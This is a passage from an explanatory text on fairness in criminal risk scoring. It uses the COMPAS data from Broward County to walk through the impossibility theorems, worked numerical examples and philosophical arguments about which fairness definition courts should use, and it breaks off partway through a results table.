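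ProPublica's answer to another criticism, that it had neglected base rates, was weaker. It cited likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders get the higher-risk label. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black defendants. ProPublica concluded from this that a white defendant with the label was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with it. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with the label reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change an estimate of risk, but the final estimate also depends on the base rate, which was higher for black defendants.

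The reporters had also claimed that the difference in risk between high and low scores varied by race. Flores and colleagues replied that this result was not statistically significant by the usual cut-off, even with more than 10,000 people, and that they found no such variation by race in their own models.

Neither side noticed the most serious error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year rule unevenly. The court records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed the people scored after that date who had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did. Removing those 998 as well changes some figures a great deal and others hardly at all:

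| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Share of higher-risk labels followed by a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting ProPublica's file does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. Its main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's case becomes slightly weaker, because the gap in predictive parity grows from about 4 points to 6, and more than half of the white defendants labelled higher risk had no new arrest. Northpointe had relied on the same faulty file, as had Flores and colleagues.

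Researchers still use these records and disagree about them. In 2026, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used them to argue that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in their training data. But ProPublica assembled the records from people COMPAS had already scored, and COMPAS's own training data are private. The analysis can show what happens when someone trains a model on Broward's records, but it cannot show that COMPAS worsened the bias in its own training data.

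### The verdicts reverse for men and women

COMPAS comes close to predictive parity by race but is far from error rate balance. The opposite is true by sex. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Allen Downey (2025) divided the same 7,214 defendants by sex (19% were women) and used the same cut-off as ProPublica.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
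| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Share of higher-risk labels followed by a new arrest | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Share of lower-risk labels followed by no new arrest | 67.0% | 75.7% |

COMPAS treats the sexes almost equally by ProPublica's standard, but it is unfair to women by Northpointe's, because the same label means a lower risk for a woman than for a man. At every score, women were less likely than men to be arrested again. Downey estimates that women's scores were one to two points higher than the scores of men with the same actual risk. The analysis uses ProPublica's uncorrected file, so the base rates are probably too high for both sexes, but Barenstein's correction would not change the false positive rates.

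Berk and colleagues had constructed a similar case with invented parole figures. Error rates were 40% for both men and women, but predictions of failure were wrong 40% of the time for women and 25% of the time for men. The groups differed only in that the men's table contained twice as many people who failed on parole.

Downey also calculated that the labels would have the same predictive value for both sexes if the threshold were about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. A court could only approximate these thresholds, because COMPAS scores are whole numbers. At those thresholds, the false positive rate would be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the false negative rate would be 31% for men and 74% for women. Equalising predictive value would create a larger gap in false positive rates than the one ProPublica found between black and white defendants.

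In 2016, ProPublica also estimated that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, and warned that officials might overlook the difference. That warning relies on Northpointe's idea of fairness, that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Lowenkamp, one of ProPublica's critics, applied the same idea in the PCRA studies, which found a problem for sex but not for race.

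Anyone who uses predictive parity to defend COMPAS on race should therefore accept that it was unfair to women in Broward County, which did not use the tool's separate version for women.

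## Why can the fairness definitions not all be met at once?

When two groups have different base rates, a high-risk label that is sometimes wrong cannot be equally reliable in both groups and also have the same error rates in both. Northpointe and ProPublica could therefore each be right about COMPAS by their own standard. The proof uses only the two-by-two table of labels and outcomes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that in the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS, researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they cannot all hold at once.

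### The identity behind the conflict

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high-risk who have a new arrest, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups.

1. The tool correctly labels everyone with a new arrest except the false negatives, so the number of true positives is TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
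2. If 60% of high-risk labels are right, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true positives. In general, the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest.

Putting these together, N cancels and leaves the identity that Chouldechova published:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The identity holds whether the labels come from software, a judge or a coin toss, as long as some of the high-risk labels are right. The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of a new arrest. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other two terms are also the same, so the false positive rates must differ in proportion to those odds.

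Suppose a county has two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 60% of high-risk labels are right and the false negative rate is 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 300 | 180 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 300 | 580 |
| **PPV** | 300/500 = **60%** | 180/300 = **60%** |
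| **False negative rate** | 200/500 = **40%** | 120/300 = **40%** |
| **False positive rate** | 200/500 = **40%** | 120/700 = **17%** |

Group A has more people who will be arrested again, so it gets more high-risk labels, and 40% of those labels are wrong. It also has fewer people who will not be arrested again. Both differences raise its false positive rate, which is the number of wrong high-risk labels divided by the number of people who are not arrested again.

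Suppose the county requires equal false positive rates. It could raise Group B's rate to 40% by wrongly labelling 280 people as high-risk instead of 120. With the false negative rate unchanged, only 180 of Group B's 460 high-risk labels would be right, so PPV would fall to 39%. This would harm 160 more people in Group B without helping anyone in Group A.

The county could instead bring Group A's false positive rate down to 17% and keep PPV at 60%. It would then have to cut Group A's high-risk labels from 500 to about 214, and would miss 74% of the people in that group with a new arrest. The choices match three that Chouldechova lists:

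| What the county keeps equal | What then differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate | 40% | 17% |
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate | 74% | 40% |
| Both error rates | PPV | 60% | 39% |

Chouldechova calculates that in Broward County, equalising false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would raise the false negative rate for black defendants from 28% to around 70%. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ may be preferable in some cases, which a court could do by using a different threshold for each group.

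*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of such a change, using a calibrated score and the same base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% for the first group and 9.3% for the second, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and reduces its false negative rate to 26.6%, both close to the first group's. But the identity implies that only about 54% of the second group's high-risk labels would then be correct, compared with 73% of the first group's.

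### The theorem for scores

A label discards information, because someone just above the threshold gets the same label as someone far above it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of 70%, 70% have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
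- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error rate balance from labels to scores. If harmless people in one group get higher scores than harmless people in another, they, in the paper's words, "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

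The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. To see how a reasonable score fails, suppose a tool gives everyone a calibrated score of either 70% or 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who score 70% | 600, of whom 420 have a new arrest | 200, of whom 140 have a new arrest |
| People who score 20% | 400, of whom 80 have a new arrest | 800, of whom 160 have a new arrest |
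| **Base rate** | **50%** | **30%** |
| Average score, people with a new arrest | 62% | 43% |
| Average score, people without a new arrest | 38% | 24% |

The proof takes two steps. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of new arrests. In Group A, for example, 600 scores of 70% add up to 420, which is exactly how many of those people have a new arrest. The average score in each group therefore equals its base rate. If y is the average score of people with a new arrest and x is the average score of everyone else, then

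p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For Group A the equation is x = 1 − y, and for Group B it is x = 3/7 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means everyone with a new arrest had a score of 100% and everyone else had a score of 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would not force perfect prediction.

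The result covers any way of producing scores, including estimates by judges and methods that use group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that more women than men carry. Any imperfect test for carriers must give misleading probabilities for at least one sex, or estimate a higher average risk for one sex than the other among healthy people or among carriers.

### What the two exceptions are worth

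No risk score comes close to perfect prediction. Equal base rates are more realistic, but they make it possible to meet all three conditions without guaranteeing it. A tool that gives everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three, but a judge would learn nothing about individuals from it. A more informative tool could still fail to meet them. Suppose half of each group has a new arrest, but the available records divide Group A into people with a 90% or 10% chance and Group B into people with a 55% or 45% chance. If the tool's scores match these chances, people with a new arrest will have an average score of 82% in Group A and 50.5% in Group B. A designer could make these averages equal by making Group A's scores less informative, but the scores would then be less accurate.

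Smola and Smola point out that, for labels, predictive parity and equal error rates are also compatible if the label has no false positives, even if it misses many people. In the identity, a PPV of 100% makes the false positive rate zero whatever the base rate. A court might come close to this by labelling only the few people for whom the evidence is overwhelming, but forecasts of crime are rarely that certain.

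### The approximate version

Kleinberg and colleagues also considered conditions that hold only approximately, to within a proportion ε. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the average scores of people with a new arrest may differ between groups by 1% of their value. The groups' base rates must then be within f(ε) of each other, or the average score of people with a new arrest must be at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

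f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105, so the base rates must be within 10.5 percentage points of each other, or people with a new arrest must have an average score of at least 89.5%. For a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32. Broward County's base rates were about 12 points apart, so at that tolerance the theorem does not rule out a score that approximately meets all three conditions, though it does not show that one exists.

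### How large is the conflict?

The exact theorems prove that some gap must exist but not how large it is. Smola and Smola derive an equation that measures it. For a calibrated score,

(p_A − p_B) × (e₁ + e₀) = p_B × d₁ + (1 − p_B) × d₀

On the left, e₁ is how far the average score of Group A members with a new arrest falls below 100%, and e₀ is how far the average score of those without one is above zero. On the right, d₁ is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with a new arrest, and d₀ is the same gap among people without one.

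In the example with scores of 70% and 20%, the left side is 0.20 × (0.38 + 0.38) = 0.152. The right side is a weighted average of the two gaps, so that average must be about 15 percentage points. In the version of the COMPAS data that Smola and Smola use, the base rates differ by 13.2 points. A calibrated score with errors as large as those in the example would have gaps averaging about 10 points on that data (0.132 × 0.76). The conflict shrinks if the base rates move closer together or if prediction improves.

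Base rates also do not fully explain the gap that ProPublica found. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. If PPV and the false negative rate had been equal across the two groups, the ratio would have been 1.63, which is the ratio of the groups' odds of a new arrest. The lower false negative rate for black defendants raised the ratio, and their slightly higher PPV offset part of that increase. Some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once the label was about equally reliable for both groups, but the theorem did not require the false positive rates to differ this much.

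### Which definitions are compatible?

Many combinations remain possible when base rates differ:

| Combination | Possible with unequal base rates? |
|---|---|
| Calibration and predictive parity | Yes |
| Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates | Yes |
| Predictive parity and one equal error rate | Yes |
| Predictive parity and equal shares labelled high risk | Yes |
| Predictive parity and both equal error rates | Only if the label has no false positives or no true positives |
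| Both equal error rates and equal shares labelled high risk | Only if the label is uninformative |
| Calibration and equal average scores | No |

Even calibrated scores can produce labels that are more reliable for one group than another. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method for choosing labels that avoids this. If the scores are only approximately calibrated, the resulting gap in positive predictive value (PPV) between groups is at most twice the largest calibration error. For example, if the scores are never off by more than 3 percentage points, the groups' PPVs would differ by at most 6 percentage points.

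The county can meet both predictive parity and equal shares if it labels 250 people high risk in each group and is right about 150 of the 250. It would then miss 70% of the people with a new arrest in Group A and 50% in Group B.

Equal shares and equal error rates conflict for a different reason. The share of a group with a high-risk label is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the shares differ by

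(p_A − p_B) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

If two groups have different base rates of new arrest, a tool can meet both statistical parity and equalized odds only if people with a new arrest are no more likely to get the tool's label than anyone else. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) likewise concludes that meeting both standards requires either equal base rates or a random classifier.

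In practice this conflict can be mild. In the COMPAS data, Smola and Smola looked for the most informative label with equal error rates. People with a new arrest were about 31 percentage points more likely to be labelled high risk than other people. The equation above gives a gap of only 4 points in the shares labelled high risk (0.132 × 0.31), whereas the gap in ProPublica's analysis was 24 points. When they applied the rule to defendants held back for testing, the combined gaps in shares and error rates were almost twice the theoretical minimum, but there were too few defendants to tell whether this was chance. Equalising error rates also made the label less informative for one group. With the best threshold for each group, the difference in labelling between people with and without a new arrest was 37 points in one group and 31 in the other, and the rule had to bring the first group down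 to 31.

Passing several fairness tests does not prove that a tool is fair. In their main theorem, Smola and Smola prove that if the distributions of two groups' data differ, a tool can pass every test on any finite list of tests that compare the groups' averages and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. Some of these differences will be harmless, and they acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. A developer who reports passed tests therefore still has to explain why those tests are the important ones.

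### Base rates are not facts of nature

The theorems take recorded base rates as given, even if unequal policing has distorted them. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness constraint may correct this distortion, so lower accuracy measured against arrests is not necessarily a real loss.

Base rates can also change in response to what courts do. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose how to behave partly based on how a system will classify them and what will follow. In their model, the system's designer first adds randomness to the labels until both error rates are equal across groups, then changes the penalties or rewards attached to the labels until both groups behave the same way. The base rates are then equal, so error rate balance and predictive parity both hold.

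The drawback is that people with the same label may face different consequences depending on their group. If the groups were racial, a US court would have to justify punishing one race more than another for the same label, which would be very hard under strict scrutiny. Penn and Patty describe this policy to show what avoiding the theorem's conclusion would require, but they do not recommend it. The policy also depends on people knowing the penalties and adjusting their behaviour to them.

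### Can a tool come close enough?

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that the impossibility theorem is much less restrictive if small gaps between groups are allowed, such as false positive rates of 20% and 21%, to which few officials would object. They used a computer to count the combinations of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate, in whole percentage points, that satisfy the identity in two groups. They repeated the count with the largest acceptable gap set at 0, 2, 5 and 10 percentage points. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of workable combinations rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points.

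Bell and colleagues found that, with a tolerance of 5 points, there were workable combinations when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Groups with base rates near 50% had more workable combinations than groups for which the outcome was rare.

They then examined five real datasets on exam results in Ukraine, school performance in Portugal, loan defaults in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and census data from New York. For each pairing of an outcome with a trait, such as commuting time with race, they checked whether any set of people could be selected that approximately met all three standards, with 30% of the selections wrong. Such a set existed in 29 of 32 cases. One of the three exceptions was the German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. The gap between racial groups in commuting time was slightly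 larger, but the base rates were closer to 50%, and suitable sets existed when the selection covered between 5% and 55% of people.

None of the datasets concerns crime. More importantly, the researchers already knew the outcomes when they made their selections. Their work proves that a fair selection exists, but not that a tool could find it from the facts available beforehand. Finding it is the harder part of the problem, because a court doesn't know who will be arrested.

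A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when a tool labels very few people high risk. Suppose the tool in the invented county labels 83 people in Group A, of whom 50 have a new arrest, and 50 people in Group B, of whom 30 do. PPV is about 60% and the false negative rate is 90% in both groups. The false positive rates are 6.6% and 2.9%, which are within 5 points. But a person without a new arrest is 2.3 times as likely to be labelled high risk in Group A as in Group B, nearly the same ratio as in the original example. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people makes fair sets easier to find, which they attribute to higher PPV. Part of the reason may be that small rates cannot differ by many points.

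Broward County's recorded base rates also allow black and white defendants to have similar error rates and PPVs. Chouldechova mapped the error rates possible for black defendants if their PPV could differ from white defendants' by 5, 10 or 12.5 points, and found a wide range even for small differences. For example, the identity allows a false positive rate of 28.4%, a false negative rate of 52.6% and a PPV of 63.9% for black defendants, all within 5 points of the actual figures for white defendants. The county would then fail to flag more than half of the black defendants with a new arrest, compared with 28% in ProPublica's analysis. The identity does not show whether COMPAS scores could produce these rates.

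### From error rates to sentences

When a high-risk label carries a fixed extra penalty, a gap in false positive rates becomes a gap in average punishment, as with the 30 extra days in the Broward example. Chouldechova extends this to people who are arrested again, using a rule that gives the minimum sentence in a permitted range to people labelled low risk and the maximum to people labelled high risk. The average sentence in any group is then

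minimum + (maximum − minimum) × share labelled high risk

That share is FPR among people without a new arrest and 1 − FNR among people with one. If the range is 6 to 18 months, the county's two groups receive these average sentences:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without a new arrest | 6 + 12 × 0.40 = 10.8 months | 6 + 12 × 0.17 = 8.1 months | 2.7 months |
| People with a new arrest | 6 + 12 × 0.60 = 13.2 months | 6 + 12 × 0.60 = 13.2 months | None |

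Among people with a new arrest, the same rule with COMPAS labels would also give black defendants sentences 2.4 months longer on average, because their false negative rate was lower.

If the minimum is no time in custody, the ratio of false positive rates becomes the ratio of the two groups' chances of being locked up, among people without a new arrest. Such a person in Group A would be 2.3 times as likely to go to prison as one in Group B.

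A court could avoid the sudden jump at the threshold by increasing the sentence gradually with the score. Chouldechova's second rule gives the minimum sentence for a COMPAS score of 1 and adds a ninth of the sentencing range for each further point, reaching the maximum at 10. If the range is 6 to 18 months, a score of 4 means 10 months and a score of 5 means just over 11, whereas the threshold rule would give 6 and 18. But the gradual rule turns any gap between groups' average scores into a gap in months, so if a score fails Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions, average sentences will differ between groups as well.

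Chouldechova applied both rules to the Broward data, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Under both rules, black defendants would have received longer sentences on average than white defendants charged with similarly serious offences, both among people who reoffended and among those who did not. The exception was the most serious category of felony, which had few cases and no statistically significant difference. The data did not contain enough information to calculate Pennsylvania's prior record score, so Chouldechova assumed the same score for everyone. The sentences are also hypothetical. Real judges often depart from recommendations, as they did in Virginia, and this could narrow or widen the gap.

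A legislature can reduce the gap in sentences without changing the tool. If the high-risk label added 6 months instead of 12, every gap calculated above for the two-sentence rule would be half as large. The complaint changes if the label brings help instead of punishment. If a court offered drug treatment only to people labelled high risk, then in a group with a higher false negative rate, a larger share of the people who went on to be arrested would have missed out on treatment.

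## Which definition of fairness should a court use?

The theorems prove that a court usually has to give up at least one definition of fairness, but they do not establish which one matters least. To work that out, philosophers and legal scholars ask whether violating a given definition wrongs anyone.

### Must a score mean the same thing for everyone?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) tests the definitions on an imaginary case in which the predictions seem faultless. Each person holds a weighted coin, correctly labeled with its chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads whenever the score is above 50%. It has no information about the rooms. Nobody could predict better, because the label contains everything there is to know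 about the toss.

Suppose the people are divided as follows, and each type of coin lands heads exactly as often as its label implies.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
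| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |

The algorithm is calibrated, because a given score means the same chance of heads in either room. It fails predictive parity, error rate balance and equal shares but wrongs no one, so Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of these three. The example gives no reason to reject calibration, and Hedden also argues in its favor. If the same score is evidence of different risks in two groups, using it amounts to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*).

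The rooms also show why error rates are hard to interpret. The base rates are equal and the algorithm applies one threshold to everyone, yet Room B has more errors of both kinds because its coins are all close to 50%. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold makes a difference to people at the margin, whose risk is close to it, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people whose risk is far from it. Error rates therefore vary with the spread of risk in a group, even when a court treats every borderline case alike.

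Each coin's label states its true chance, whereas a real risk score is an average over people who share a few recorded facts. Suppose someone smudges the labels in Room B, so that the algorithm gives all 20 people there a score of 50%. The scores are still calibrated, but a person in Room B with a 40% coin no longer gets a lower score for it, while people in Room A are still scored on their own coins. This example doesn't refute Hedden's argument, which claims only that calibration is necessary for fairness. But a court that checked only calibration would miss the problem.

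*Algorithmic Fairness* summarises a different objection from Lily Hu. A score can mean the same thing for black and white defendants but different things for other pairs of groups, and no imperfect score is calibrated for every group people belong to. COMPAS scores, for example, were close to calibrated by race but overstated women's risk. Someone who defends a tool as calibrated therefore needs some other basis for deciding which groups count.

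Benjamin Eva proposes a looser standard, that the average score in each group should match the group's base rate. Any calibrated score meets this standard, but so does a score that is wrong about every individual, as long as the group averages are right. Eva's intuition is that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. The encyclopedia entry gives airport security as a counterexample, since everyone's bag is scanned although passengers pose different risks, and many people think this makes the procedure fair.

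### Would anyone be better off in the other group?

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. The main example is a teacher who grades papers from two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and 80% of the teacher's Bs in each section are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
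| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| **Share of Bs that are wrong** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **False positive rate** | 2/20 = **10%** | 4/10 = **40%** |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have applied the same standard to the same paper. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 were wrong, Section 1's false positive rate would be 15%. That is still far below Section 2's, but Filbert should be glad to be in Section 2.

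The general argument is that a higher false positive rate in their own group gives people no reason to prefer to belong to the other group. Without such a reason, they have no complaint that the procedure is unfair to their group. If nobody has such a complaint, the unequal rates alone do not make the procedure unfair.

Long also imagines a programme that gives cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. With Broward County's scores, black defendants would again have the higher false positive rate. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants, so some would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got money. If unequal rates were unfair in themselves, fairness would give at least some reason to do this, and Long sees none. A defender of error rates can reply that receiving money by mistake does not injure the recipient, so the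 rate matters only when the label does harm. But a defender who says this grants much of Long's point, because the complaint is then about the harm rather than the unequal rates themselves.

Long suggests that unequal rates seem so unfair because people are thinking of a lottery. If organisers know that 150 people are equally entitled to 120 places, fairness requires giving each person the same 20% chance of exclusion, whether they are men or women. A bail judge does not know which defendants are harmless, and so cannot hold a lottery among them.

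But Filbert's story doesn't explain why the error rates differ between sections. If the teacher had a 10% chance of misgrading each A paper in either section, Section 2 would have one wrong B instead of four, along with its 16 correct Bs. Then 94% of its Bs would be right, and the grades would no longer be equally reliable across sections. Long's numbers are possible only if A papers in Section 2 look more like B papers, or if knowing a paper's section influences the teacher. Filbert has a complaint about his section's treatment only in the second case. The false positive rate doesn't show which case applies, but it does give someone a reason to check.

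In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines the opposite case, in which the chance of a mistake is the same for both groups but reliability differs. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining the experience that a job requires, so 180 of 500 male applicants are qualified but only 20 of 500 female applicants. A hiring committee has a 90% chance of judging any applicant correctly, regardless of sex.

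| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| **False positive rate** | 32/320 = **10%** | 48/480 = **10%** |
| **False negative rate** | 18/180 = **10%** | 2/20 = **10%** |
| **Share of "qualified" verdicts that are right** | 162/194 = **84%** | 18/66 = **27%** |

Researchers often test employers for bias by sending them identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass that test, but it treats men unfairly by the calibration standard, because being judged qualified is much stronger evidence of ability in a man than in a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen finds this conclusion hard to believe. Even if the committee gave every man five extra points, its verdict could still be more reliable for men, and they could still claim unfair treatment by that standard.

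Lippert-Rasmussen asks why unequal reliability would be unfair in court if it is not unfair in hiring. It should not matter whether software or a committee decides, whether the decision harms or benefits people, or whether the state makes it. Long's argument also seems to count against requiring calibration. An unqualified man had a 10% chance of being mistaken for a qualified one. He would have had the same chance as a woman, so he has no reason to wish he were a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that unequal calibration is unfair only when it comes from something other than different base rates.

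This argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks courts are different. One plausible difference is that a judge uses a score to estimate a probability. If a 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 40% risk for another, a judge who treated all 7s alike would be applying two thresholds without knowing it. The employer would have a similar problem if it saw only the verdict, since 48 of the 66 women it approved would be unqualified. The hiring case seems fair because the committee responds the same way to the same evidence, whoever the applicant is. The same is true of the coin algorithm and, on the charitable reading, of the teacher. All three cases therefore support treating similar individuals alike more directly than they support any comparison of group rates.

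Lippert-Rasmussen says fairness might favour adjusting COMPAS scores by race, but he does not conclude that judges should do so, because the need to prevent crime and preserve trust in the courts could outweigh fairness.

### Does the balance of errors reveal unequal concern?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman agrees that calibration matters but argues that fairness mostly concerns what people do. A calibrated score helps a judge form the right belief about a defendant's risk, but to decide what to do, the judge also needs a view of how bad each kind of mistake is.

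Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a court wrongly acquitted ten white defendants for every one it wrongly convicted, but only one black defendant for each it wrongly convicted, observers would suspect that it cared less about innocent black people. In ProPublica's data, the ratio was about 1.5 for black defendants (805 to 532) and about 0.8 for white defendants (349 to 461). Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfairness itself. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar view from Babic and Johnson King, who take the difference as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups.

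The suspicion may be mistaken. In the earlier example, a calibrated tool gives everyone a score of 70% or 20%. If a court labels everyone who scores 70% high risk, Group A has 180 false positives and 80 false negatives, a ratio of 2.25. Group B has 60 and 160, a ratio of 0.375. The ratios differ by a factor of six, although the court used the same scores and threshold for everyone and so weighed the two errors the same way in both groups.

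Hellman's measure is also more compatible with the others than ProPublica's is. In the invented county where 60% of high-risk labels were right in both groups, Group A had 200 false positives and 200 false negatives, and Group B had 120 of each. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is 1 in both groups, although their false positive rates are 40% and 17%. A county can therefore satisfy both Hellman's measure and Northpointe's even when base rates differ.

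Hellman's preferred remedy is more accurate prediction, which reduces errors without setting one group's interests against another's. This may require knowing a person's race. Suppose frequent changes of address predicted missed court dates among white defendants but not among black defendants. A tool that could use race to decide whether to count address changes would make fewer mistakes about black defendants. Hellman argues that using race to choose other inputs does not necessarily count as unequal treatment in US law, though a state that tried it would probably face a legal challenge.

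*Algorithmic Fairness* also discusses a related test proposed by Lazar and Stone. Under this test, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Unlike a demand for equal rates, this test would never require developers to make predictions worse for one group just to match another.

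### What does it cost to depart from one threshold?

Some researchers would set the group statistics aside and apply one risk threshold to everyone. Suppose a court has room to detain 300 people. If it releases a person with a 35% risk of committing a crime and instead detains someone from another group with a 25% risk, the number of people in jail stays the same, but the expected number of crimes rises by 0.1. Ten such exchanges lead to one extra crime, on average, and jail ten people who would have gone home if they had belonged to the other group.

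In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated the total effect of fairness conditions in Broward County by comparing rules that each detain 30% of defendants. The baseline rule detains the people with the highest estimated risk of committing a violent crime, whatever their race. Each of the other rules must also meet a fairness condition.

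| Fairness condition | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the baseline rule would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of each race detained | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal shares detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

If released defendants committed 100 violent crimes under the baseline rule, requiring equal false positive rates would raise the number to 107. Someone could reasonably accept this increase in exchange for equal rates. The figures come from one county, count arrests rather than crimes, and assume that the county keeps the number of detainees fixed. The county could prevent some of the extra crimes by detaining more people, but this would shift the burden to defendants.

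Long accepts the case for a single threshold only when mistakes are equally bad for members of every group. Detention may do more damage to black defendants and their communities, for instance because many of their neighbours are already in jail. That extra harm, rather than the base rate, could then justify a higher threshold for them. But Long asks whether counting harm to other people would also let a court detain irritating people more readily, because fewer people would miss them. In the US, a threshold that depended on race would also have to survive strict scrutiny.

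### Is that cost overstated?

The figures above measure safety by arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this overstates how much safety a court gives up for fairness. If police arrest one group more often than its conduct warrants, a rule that predicts arrests less well may predict crime better. In the earlier example of unequal policing, both groups reoffended equally often, so a tool that gave them the same average score would be closer to the truth, even though it would look less accurate when checked against arrest records.

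Their evidence comes from the Broward records. They first used three methods to compare black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics. One method gave more weight to types of people who were under-represented in a group, another matched individuals and discarded those without a match, and a third used machine learning to sort people into comparable sets. Black defendants' COMPAS scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method. The researchers then trained a standard statistical model on the records. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high-risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

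Next, they looked for versions of the model that met a fairness condition, and checked the labels against later arrests in a corrected version of ProPublica's file. The totals below are sums of their published counts for 1,244 people, of whom police rearrested 441. Each fair model has its own standard model for comparison.

| Model | Labelled high risk | High risk, not rearrested | Low risk, rearrested | Labels correct |
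|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74% |
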